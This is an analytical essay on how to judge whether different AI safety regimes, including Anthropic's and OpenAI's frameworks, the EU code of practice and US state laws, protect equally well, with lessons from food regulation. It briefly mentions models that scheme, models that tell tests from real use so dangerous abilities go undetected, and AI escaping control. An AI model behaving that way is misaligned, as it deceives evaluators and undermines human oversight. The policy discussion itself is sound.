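# Judging whether differently designed AI safety regimes give equivalent protection

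## What it means for two safety regimes to protect equally

Some AI systems are now capable enough that their developers and regulators worry about catastrophes such as a biological attack planned with an AI's help, a crippling cyberattack, or a system escaping human control. A safety regime is everything a developer or government does to limit such risks, including its policy, tests, safeguards, oversight and enforcement. Regimes differ a great deal, and more and more people have to judge whether one protects as well as another.

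Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed itself to making such a judgement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, says what Anthropic will do once every competitor with a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that can automate AI research) can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors" and delay its own work until it does.

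Suppose the competitor is OpenAI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a regime organized by stage, with sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse once the public does. Anthropic's policy starts from a short list of dangerous abilities and, for each, the safety argument a developer should be able to make. Anthropic's staff would have to decide which regime leaves less danger, though they would know their own from the inside and OpenAI's mostly from what it publishes.

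The assessor is whoever judges whether two regimes protect equally. The assessor compares a candidate regime (here Anthropic's own) with a reference regime (here OpenAI's), which serves as the standard. Regulators and auditors are starting to face the same task. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expects developers either to have signed the EU's code of practice or to comply "another way". In the United States, six companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

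### The parts of a safety regime

Most frontier AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy for managing catastrophic risk that also has names such as "scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have one. Most of the commitments in these frameworks are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

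Comparisons usually start with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for any model. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems placed where they could commit sabotage, and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks, so an assessor who tried to match the two companies' thresholds one by one would find no match for the hazard that has lately worried OpenAI most.

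Developers use evaluations to test whether a model has reached a threshold. The results depend on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability. If testers put too little effort into it, a dangerous model can look harmless. Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release.

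Safeguards are meant to keep a model's dangerous abilities from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (separate programs that spot and block dangerous exchanges), restrict some functions to vetted customers and watch for abuse. Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copies them can run the model with every safeguard removed.

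Oversight determines who decides and who checks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides the work inside a company into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A regulator outside the company may also have its own powers. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

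The parts of a safety regime can substitute for one another. A developer that lets only forty vetted laboratories use its biology model can probably use weaker classifiers than one that offers the same model to everyone. Comparing two regimes part by part is therefore a less reliable way to judge whether they protect equally than it seems.

### Same rules, same aim, same risk

The same rule can give very different amounts of protection, so two regimes with identical rules are not necessarily equivalent. Two developers may both promise to have experts attack their safeguards before release, but one may give twenty specialists two months while the other gives three people an afternoon. Different rules can also protect equally well. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers implement techniques such as filtering and training on human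 feedback in different ways and may still get equivalent results.

Equal protection may also mean that the two regimes have the same objective. OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic wants developers to show that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Neither "sufficiently" nor "significantly" comes with a number, so the two aims may differ despite sounding alike, and having an aim is no evidence of achieving it. Anthropic concedes in its policy that developers may hold very different views of good risk assessment. Martino Lena sees the same difficulty in the EU, where the AI Office has to enforce the law using definitions that are partly the companies' own and hard to compare.

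The remaining possibility is that the two regimes leave the same residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the developer has applied its safeguards. Only this claim is about protection, because rules and objectives are means. How well a regime protects people depends on how much harm they can still expect when it is in effect. The claims about rules and objectives are much easier to check, which is one reason legal and company tests of equivalence so often rely on them. Either can serve as evidence about residual risk, but the assessor still has to explain why matching rules or objectives would leave the same risk.

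### A definition, and what it demands

Take a single hazard, *h*, such as a biological attack carried out with an AI's help. A candidate regime C is equivalent to a reference regime A for that hazard if

R_h(C) ≤ R_h(A) + δ_h

at a stated level of confidence. R_h is the expected harm per year under a regime: for each way the hazard could play out, multiply its probability in a year by the harm it would do, then add up the results. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an event that kills 100,000 people comes to 100 expected deaths a year. The last term, δ_h (delta), is the equivalence margin, the largest shortfall in protection the assessor will still count as equivalent.

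Expected harm does not distinguish steady losses from rare catastrophes. A regime under which 100 people are certain to die every year gets the same R_h as the one-in-a-thousand catastrophe, though many people would not consider the two equivalent. An assessor who cares about the difference can treat events above a certain size as a separate hazard with a tighter margin.

If the margin δ_h were zero, two regimes that protect equally would almost never be judged equivalent, because the slightest uncertainty would leave open the possibility that C is a little worse. The size of the margin is a value judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases, leaves it to regulators, users and developers to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.)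 Choosing the margin is the comparative version of that decision. They should choose it before the results come in, because afterwards they could always find a margin that gives the answer they want.

The inequality sets only a minimum, so C passes even if it is far safer than A. European transport regulation has a similar principle, known by its French initials GAMAB ("globally at least as good"). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes it as requiring that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

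The phrase "at a stated level of confidence" puts the burden of proof on the claim of equivalence. Assessors can easily go wrong here by treating the lack of a statistically significant difference as evidence of equivalence. Suppose a red team (people whose job is to break safeguards) makes 20 attempts on each of two systems and succeeds once against the reference and three times against the candidate. A standard statistical test finds no significant difference, but the true gap could easily be 25 percentage points. If the margin is five points, the candidate is far from passing. Now suppose the team makes 10,000 attempts on each system and succeeds 500 times against the reference and 600 times against the candidate. The same test finds a significant difference, but the candidate passes because the gap is almost certainly below two points.

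Success rates are only a stand-in for expected harm, but the same reasoning applies. It is easiest to report "no difference" when there is little evidence. A finding of equivalence therefore needs enough evidence to rule out a shortfall larger than the margin, and how much is enough depends on statistical power.

### Risk removed and risk left over

Developers naturally talk about how much risk their safeguards remove. The definition uses a different quantity, and the two can rank the same pair of regimes in opposite orders.

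If developer A's system would cause 10 units of expected harm a year without safeguards, and A's safeguards cut that by 90%, 1 unit remains. Developer B's system is more capable and has more users, so it would cause 100 units without safeguards. B's safeguards cut that by 95%, which leaves 5 units. They remove more expected harm than A's, both in total (95 units against 9) and as a percentage, and surely at greater expense, but the public still faces five times as much risk from B. If A is the reference and the margin is 1 unit, B may leave no more than 2 units, so its safeguards would have to remove 98% of the expected harm. To match A exactly, they would have to remove 99%.

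Taken literally, Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' "risk reduction posture" is about how much risk each company removes, when it should be about how much remains. The wording is probably accidental, since the same policy commits the company to analysing the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its mitigations. But it would still matter if an outside reviewer had to decide whether Anthropic had kept the promise.

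*Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives the example of a training method, presented by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, that cut the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. That is a big improvement, but the number of remaining cases depends on how many tasks the model handles. If a rate of 1% held up in real use, a model would scheme in about ten tasks out of a thousand, or about a hundred thousand out of ten million.

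### What the assessor has to settle first

The definition applies to each hazard separately. An assessor could instead add the hazards up and compare totals, which would let a candidate offset weak biological safeguards with excellent cyber ones. Risk managers call this kind of trade "globally at least equivalent", or GALE. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that it transfers easily to AI, where the harms range from theft to mass death to the erosion of trust and may have no common scale. Existing frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and do not state the total. Under that approach, a candidate that is worse by just under the allowed margin on each of eight hazards can pass, even though it is worse overall by nearly the sum of the eight margins.

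A more contentious choice is between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total, while marginal risk is the risk one developer's system adds, given the systems others already offer. Some authors also use "marginal risk" for the difference from any baseline, including a world without AI. A decent argument for the marginal view is that extra safeguards on one developer's model may achieve little if a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's. Williams and colleagues add that differences in risk are generally easier to measure than totals.

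The same authors show that the argument holds only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can switch to it without much trouble, and gains nothing by using both together. The argument fails for accidents, because more people using unsafe systems means more people harmed. If one system carries a 1% chance of escaping control, a second like it could double the risk.

Comparing regimes by marginal risk can also hide differences in protection. If 4 of developer B's 5 units of residual risk would occur anyway because rivals' systems offer attackers the same help, B's marginal risk is 1 unit. A's marginal risk is also 1 if nothing already available would cause the harm A's system does, so the two regimes look equal. The next developer can then count B's system as part of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how each model then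 looks only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this could let overall risk grow exponentially.

An earlier baseline avoids that drift but takes work to establish. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert review to estimate the risk without language models, and notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. Whatever the baseline, the increase in risk should be expressed as an absolute amount, not a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that it would be far worse if heart attacks killed 5% more people than if shark attacks did.

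Claims about protection should be based on absolute risk, which is what R_h measures in the definition. Marginal risk measures what would change if this one developer did more. Anthropic's policy allows some use of both. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small, and it requires approval from its board and its oversight trust when an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

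Whether two regimes protect equally also depends on which systems they cover. Developers often use their most advanced models internally before anyone outside the company sees them, and Ziosi and colleagues find that far less is known about how companies decide to do this than about how they decide on public releases. If the reference regime covers internal models and the candidate regime does not, comparing only released products will not reveal the difference.

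A comparison also has to specify the unit in which it measures risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, while the British nuclear limits they cite are per plant and per year. The choice of unit can change which regime appears more protective. If developer B has ten times as many users as developer A and leaves half the risk per user, it leaves five times the risk per year. A yearly total suits a question about the risk the public bears, while a rate per user would suit someone choosing which product to buy. A finding also needs a date, because developers revise their policies. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August.

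### Equivalent to what?

A candidate can pass the equivalence test and still be dangerous, because the reference regime may be dangerous. Adequacy is a separate test that doesn't involve the reference regime. A candidate is adequate for a hazard if R_h(C) ≤ T_h, where T_h is the most risk from that hazard that society is prepared to tolerate. If the tolerable level in the earlier example were a tenth of a unit, developer A would fail at 1 unit, and so would any developer who matched A. If it were 10 units, developer B would be adequate at 5 without being equivalent to A.

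Current reference regimes appear weak, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that a framework should state the most risk the developer will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and should build safety margins into its thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly use levels of ability to stand in for risk, and often leave out the safety margins. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. This evidence comes from documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Still, a developer that showed its framework was as good as a typical one would not have shown that it gives much protection.

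Relative standards can also weaken over repeated comparisons. If C uses the whole margin in passing against A, and a later regime D uses the whole margin in passing against C, D is two margins worse than A. After ten such steps, the newest regime is ten margins worse, even though every comparison was correct. An assessor can prevent this by comparing each new regime with the original reference, or by setting T_h and checking against that as well. Setting T_h is harder because someone has to state explicitly how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and that difficulty is a large part of the appeal of comparing regimes with each other instead.

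## Equivalence tests in AI laws and company policies

Equivalence tests appear in the EU's AI rules, in three American state laws and in the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. None combines a hazard, an equivalence margin and a level of confidence, as the definition above does. They mostly compare rules, models or single safeguards, and they leave an official or the company's staff to decide how large a difference matters. Depending on the test, the result can let a developer skip an outside evaluation or oblige it to delay its next model.

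### Meeting the EU's AI Act by other means

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", such as help with biological attacks or loss of human control. The Act states these duties broadly. Independent experts then wrote a voluntary code of practice that spells out how to meet them, and the European Commission and the EU's AI Board accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

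The Commission calls this other route "alternative adequate means". A company that takes it must tell the AI Office what measures it has put in place and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with the code's and explains the differences. Under the code, for example, qualified outsiders normally test any model that poses systemic risk. A company that used only its own testers would list that as a gap and would have to convince the AI Office that its testers are skilled and independent enough for the Act's purposes.

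A gap analysis compares a company's measures with the code, but the legal standard is the Act. A company can therefore depart from the code without breaking the law, and it could also follow the code and still break the law. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. "Adequate" also does not mean the same as "equivalent". If the code protects people better than the Act requires, a company that has not signed it could satisfy the AI Office while protecting people less well than a signatory does.

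A gap analysis compares regimes part by part, so it shows a gap wherever one safeguard is weaker than the code expects, even if another safeguard makes up for it. The explanation beside each gap has to include any safeguard that makes up for it, and an official short of time will find it easier to count gaps than to weigh explanations.

Companies that sign the code get lighter treatment. The Commission concentrates on whether they follow it, and may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. It has warned other companies to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. This is a sensible way to allocate scrutiny, but two companies with the same residual risk can face different burdens of proof. Harmonised technical standards will probably replace the code as the reference, since the Commission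 regards the code as a stopgap until the EU has such standards for these models. Unlike the code, those standards will give companies that follow them a legal presumption of compliance.

The code's security appendix pairs objectives with measures. For example, it pairs the objective of making staff harder to trick with the measure of filtering email for suspicious links and attachments. A signatory may also use a different measure, but it has to achieve the same objective and justify the choice in its report to the AI Office. This equivalence test is workable because the objective is narrow. An assessor could send fake phishing emails to the staff of two companies and compare how many people clicked.

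The chapter's preamble is more ambitious. It states that if a company can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means, other companies should consider adopting those means. This comes close to a test of residual risk, but Samwald and colleagues attach no exemption to it and do not describe how a company would demonstrate such outcomes.

Signatories also don't have to meet the code's security requirements for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download. This is a marginal-risk test, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when they can download a better one. That reasoning holds as long as "inferior" means inferior at whatever the thief wants to do. A model that scores lower overall but is better at virology would still be worth stealing, and the exemption doesn't specify whether to compare models overall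 or on particular tasks.

### How one model can stand in for another

The code's most detailed equivalence test is in its second appendix. It lets a signatory do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The signatory applies the test to one systemic risk at a time. Suppose a developer already sells a large model, wants to release a smaller, cheaper version, and is considering the risk from biological weapons.

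The developer first has to show that the large model qualifies as a "safe reference model". The model can qualify if it went through the code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report delivered to the AI Office, or if it was on the market before the safety chapter was published in July 2025. Either way, the developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. A developer that built the model is assumed to know enough. For anyone else's model, the developer must have everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think that the large model's risks are unacceptable.

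The smaller model then has to meet three conditions:

1. After looking for ways in which the smaller model could contribute to a biological attack, the developer foresees none that differ materially from those for the large model.
2. The smaller model scores no higher than the large one on any relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmark. The developer may disregard a negligible error, or a minor gain in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
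3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, for example in their tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and it has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

If the smaller model scored 61 on a virology test and the large one scored 64, the smaller model would meet the second condition for that test. It would probably fail the third condition if the developer had also connected it to software that orders DNA.

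The developer has to allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". This works in the opposite direction to an equivalence margin, because it raises the standard a candidate has to meet. If scores on the virology test vary by four points from one run to the next, a three-point difference is weak evidence that the smaller model knows less. Samwald and colleagues give no number for the width of the margin, so the developer chooses it.

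If a model passes, the developer does not have to get independent outsiders to test it before release, give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the updated report it would otherwise have to send the AI Office every six months. The developer decides for itself whether the model passes and justifies that decision in its original report.

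The large model may later lose its status as a reference, perhaps because an incident reveals an unforeseen danger. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or meet all the requirements it had skipped. The smaller model can keep its exemptions in the meantime, although a serious incident involving a similar model may require the developer to update its report sooner.

Much depends on the developer's diligence. A reference model from before July 2025 may never have had the full assessment, so a new model can qualify as "similarly safe" by comparison with one that nobody examined closely. The third condition depends on what the developer knows, and a developer that investigates less will know of fewer differences. The safety margin should compensate for missing information, but the same developer sets it. Nothing in the appendix stops a "similarly safe" model from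 becoming a reference model itself once it has completed its own assessment and the AI Office has the report. Minor gains in ability could then add up from one model to the next, as margins do in a chain of comparisons.

Even when the developer applies it well, the test compares two models, not two regimes. It does not measure how quickly a company's staff respond to abuse, how well they guard the weights or who can overrule a decision to release. A developer comparing two of its own models can mostly ignore these factors, which are the same for both, and can reasonably base its judgement on benchmark scores. The factors differ between companies, so the same scores would support a much weaker conclusion about two rivals.

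### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The enforcement powers that took effect on 2 August 2026 also allow the Commission to restrict access to the EU market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). That is a small team to check gap analyses, which rely heavily on each company's description of itself.

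The AI Office's first requests for information included additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, as Mätzler explains. The office does not appear to have published a decision on whether any non-signatory's alternative means of compliance were adequate. Companies that have not signed the code therefore have the Commission's general expectations, but no precedent for how large a gap the office will accept or what kind of explanation will convince it.

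The Commission still scrutinizes companies that have signed the code. It has sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, asking how many recent safety incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Uuk also summarizes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because its most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. Their argument applies even more strongly to alternative means, where the company both describes its own practices and writes the comparison.

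### State laws that can accept federal rules

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of frontier AI, and their laws allow for the possibility that the federal government may do so too. Each law lets a state agency designate federal laws, regulations or guidance whose requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or more stringent than" the state's own. According to *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a developer that prefers to follow a designated federal rule files a declaration with the state. The state then treats the developer as complying with the corresponding state requirement for as long as it follows the federal rule. A developer that breaks the federal rule also breaks state law, so the state can still take action.

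In California and New York this applies only to the reporting of critical safety incidents. In Illinois it also applies to developers' safety frameworks and to independent audits, which could give the Illinois agency a much harder problem. Officials can compare two reporting rules by checking which events each one covers, what a report must contain and how soon it is due. To compare requirements for safety frameworks, they would have to work out how different ways of managing catastrophic risk perform in practice, and they might well compare only the texts instead.

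The test compares what the two governments require, not how well they enforce it. A federal rule could match a state's word for word and still protect people less if the federal agency had too few staff to read the reports it received. The state can punish breaches of the federal rule, which helps, but only if it finds out about them.

The word "substantially" lets the state agency decide how large a shortfall to accept. Because developers can choose whether to switch, even a small shortfall may do more damage than it seems to. Suppose a federal rule covered the same events as the state's except near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. Developers with many near misses would have the most reason to switch to the federal rule, so the state would lose information about the companies whose reports it most needed. An agency that judged the two rules by their effect on a typical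 developer would overlook this loss.

State officials may also have a legal reason to be generous when judging whether a federal rule is equivalent to their own. American courts sometimes infer that a federal law displaces state rules on the same subject, even if the law does not say so. Morrison Foerster suggests that equivalence clauses make such a ruling less likely, because they give states a way to relieve developers of overlapping duties. An agency that rejected a slightly weaker federal rule might therefore put more of its state's law at risk. Avoiding that risk could be a respectable reason to accept the federal rule, but it would not be evidence that the rule protects people equally well.

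No state seems to have designated a federal rule yet. In September 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster still treated qualifying federal standards as a future possibility, since Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

### OpenAI's permission to relax its safeguards

The governments test whether an alternative is good enough to replace the usual requirements, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic use comparisons to decide how a rival's safeguards should affect their own.

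OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the possibility that another company will develop or release a system with dangerous abilities without "comparable safeguards". The world would then be at greater risk whatever OpenAI did, and OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce the total. In that case OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for the type of ability in question, such as cyberattack, on four conditions:

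- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, by which it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

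OpenAI makes these judgements itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The clause drew criticism in the month OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025).

The last condition requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, but OpenAI has to estimate how good the rival's safeguards are, and it would use the same estimate to decide whether it may relax its own and how far. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 97% of attempts to misuse a model and the rival's stop 95%. If OpenAI wrongly believes that the rival's stop only 80%, it may conclude that they are not comparable and lower its own to 85%. OpenAI would then be less protective than the rival without realizing it, and successful attempts on its model would rise from 3 in every hundred to 15. Sharing the supporting information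 should make such an error easier to catch, because the rival could point it out, though perhaps only by revealing more about its safeguards than it would like.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it does not use this clause. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, including public evidence about how those companies protect them. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to this more routine judgement. If the group judged weaker safeguards sufficient because rivals' models were already dangerous, OpenAI might never regard this as an adjustment it had to announce.

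The April 2025 clause still seems to be in force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In September it applied the framework to classify Astra and linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version. Constantin reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, and the new version may not keep the clause. At the end of September the company was still working on a way to codify its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

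### Anthropic's change from loosening to matching

Anthropic used to have a similar clause. Williams and Freund describe how it developed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article for the research organisation GovAI. Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, from October 2024, made loosening much easier. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. It would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

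This permission was in a footnote. In the main text, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it had to. Many readers thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct them.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, which had started from a high level of future safeguards that the company could lower if its rivals did too little. The new policy starts from a lower level, which Anthropic raises if its rivals do enough or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but changed what it promised for later. For example, it had planned to protect more capable models against theft by foreign governments, and it now only recommends such protection for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the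 developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

The July 2026 version contains three scenarios in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

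If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It has to delay its work until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. This scenario depends on competitors' capabilities, not their safeguards.

Competitors' safeguards do matter to the duty, described earlier, to match their overall risk reduction or delay. Anthropic needs strong evidence that every relevant competitor, including any that will soon have a highly capable model, can make a strong safety argument. It promises only its "best efforts" to work out how much competitors have reduced risk, and expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. In those cases, it will use its judgement.

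The remaining scenario covers individual safeguards and does not require a highly capable model. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and it could introduce something similar for about the same cost or less, it must make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but it does not have to delay anything. OpenAI's new monitoring might be an example. According to Constantin, it requires about 20% extra computing. Anthropic would have to judge whether the monitoring reduces the relevant risks significantly more than its own does, and whether it could achieve the same result for a similar cost. The first judgement would be difficult to make from outside OpenAI.

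The duty to match applies only if every competitor has strong safeguards, so one careless company can cancel it, just as one could have activated the old permission to loosen. If four competitors had excellent safeguards and a fifth had poor ones, Anthropic would not have to match the overall performance of any of them. It would still have its unconditional commitments, such as keeping at least its current protections against chemical and biological weapons.

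Comparisons with competitors can still help Anthropic justify going ahead when it considers the risk from the whole industry to be high but argues that its own systems add relatively little. It then has to explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, and how the comparison influenced its risk assessment. It also has to set out any benefits of continuing and the steps it has taken to warn the public and encourage regulation. The old policy let Anthropic lower a standard that it had promised to meet. The new policy leaves fewer such standards to lower, because the industry-wide standard is now only a recommendation, but it requires Anthropic to explain more.

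Later revisions have mostly affected when the scenarios apply. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy does not require it. In July, it specified that a constant or slowing rate of AI progress would not meet the threshold for highly capable models, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The two duties that can involve delay remain inactive while models are below that threshold.

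Williams and Freund, who write in a personal capacity, at first disliked the February rewrite. The promise to pause had meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation. They think a report that admits to a high risk and justifies the release anyway would not provoke the same reaction. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and some may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs without becoming more open in return. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is that no company can reasonably act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that do not depend on anyone else, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

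They viewed the policy more favourably after studying it more closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the footnote meant that it didn't have to. Keeping both the promise to pause and the footnote would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that the extra risk from its models was small even when it wasn't. They would rather Anthropic were honest about what it will do. They also welcome its new risk reports, which cover some models used only by its staff, and its promise to match better safeguards, which they hope will encourage a "race to the top".

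Their point about incentives is good, but the new policy has the same problem. Anthropic now has a reason to conclude that at least one competitor's safety argument is weak, because that conclusion frees it from the duty to match. Anthropic has said that outside bodies should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic itself decides whether the condition that would require it to delay has been met.

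### Which mistakes weaken protection

In most of these tests, the dangerous mistake is to find equivalence where there is none, but under OpenAI's clause it is to miss an equivalence that exists.

| Question for the assessor | Result of a mistaken "yes" | Result of a mistaken "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Do a company's alternative measures satisfy the EU's AI Act? | The company keeps inadequate measures | The company replaces measures that worked |
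| Is a new model similarly safe to the reference model? | A more dangerous model goes without outside testing | The developer arranges tests it could have skipped |
| Is a federal rule substantially equivalent to the state's? | Developers can switch to a weaker rule | Developers have to follow two sets of rules |
| Does a rival have safeguards comparable to OpenAI's? | OpenAI keeps safeguards that it could have relaxed | OpenAI may relax its safeguards without good reason |
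| Have all of Anthropic's relevant competitors contained catastrophic risk? | Anthropic may delay in order to match them | Anthropic escapes a duty that should apply |
| Does Anthropic already match those competitors? | Anthropic goes ahead with weaker protection than theirs | Anthropic delays or adds safeguards unnecessarily |

The burden of proof should therefore depend on which finding would let a developer do less. When that is a finding of equivalence, whoever asserts it should have to prove it. Under OpenAI's clause, the company could do less if a rival's safeguards were not comparable, so OpenAI should have to prove that they are not. Its promise to confirm this rigorously correctly places the burden on OpenAI. If it knows little about a rival, it has to keep its own safeguards as they are.

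Anthropic's duty to match places the burden of proof less safely. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are safe, so Anthropic can continue when it lacks information. If a competitor published almost nothing about its safeguards, OpenAI would have no grounds to relax its own, but Anthropic would have no duty to catch up, however good the competitor's safeguards were.

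## How food, aviation, rail, data protection and banking regulators judge equivalence

A country that wants to sell beef to the United States has to prove that its slaughterhouse inspections protect Americans as well as American ones do, and it can lose the market if it stops sending evidence. Regulators in aviation, rail, data protection and banking have also spent twenty years or more judging protections unlike their own. An AI assessor could borrow a good deal from their procedures and learn as much from the cases they got wrong.

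### Food: the exporter has to prove it

Article 4 of the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* requires an importing country to accept food safety measures that differ from its own if the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importer's "appropriate level" of protection. The importer chooses that level, which amounts to the most risk it will accept. The exporter must give the importer reasonable access for inspections and tests.

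The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards on behalf of two UN agencies. Its *Guidelines on the Judgement of Equivalence of Sanitary Measures* (2003) turn this rule into a procedure. The exporting country identifies the measure it would like to replace and asks what it is for. The importing country explains which risk the measure addresses and how it controls that risk, then specifies an objective basis for comparing the two measures. The exporter submits its evidence only after this basis is set, just as an assessor should set an equivalence margin before seeing the evidence. The importer should raise any doubts early, suggest how the exporter might resolve them, and give reasons if it refuses.

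The Codex Alimentarius Commission expects equivalence to be measured numerically for a specific requirement, such as a limit on bacteria, and judged qualitatively for a country's food laws. An importer that has traded with the exporter for years may need to examine only the disputed measure, while an exporter without that history has to show more of its system. The World Organisation for Animal Health takes a similar approach. Its *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* recommends risk assessment because this lets an assessor compare how two measures affect the same step in the route by which a disease could arrive.

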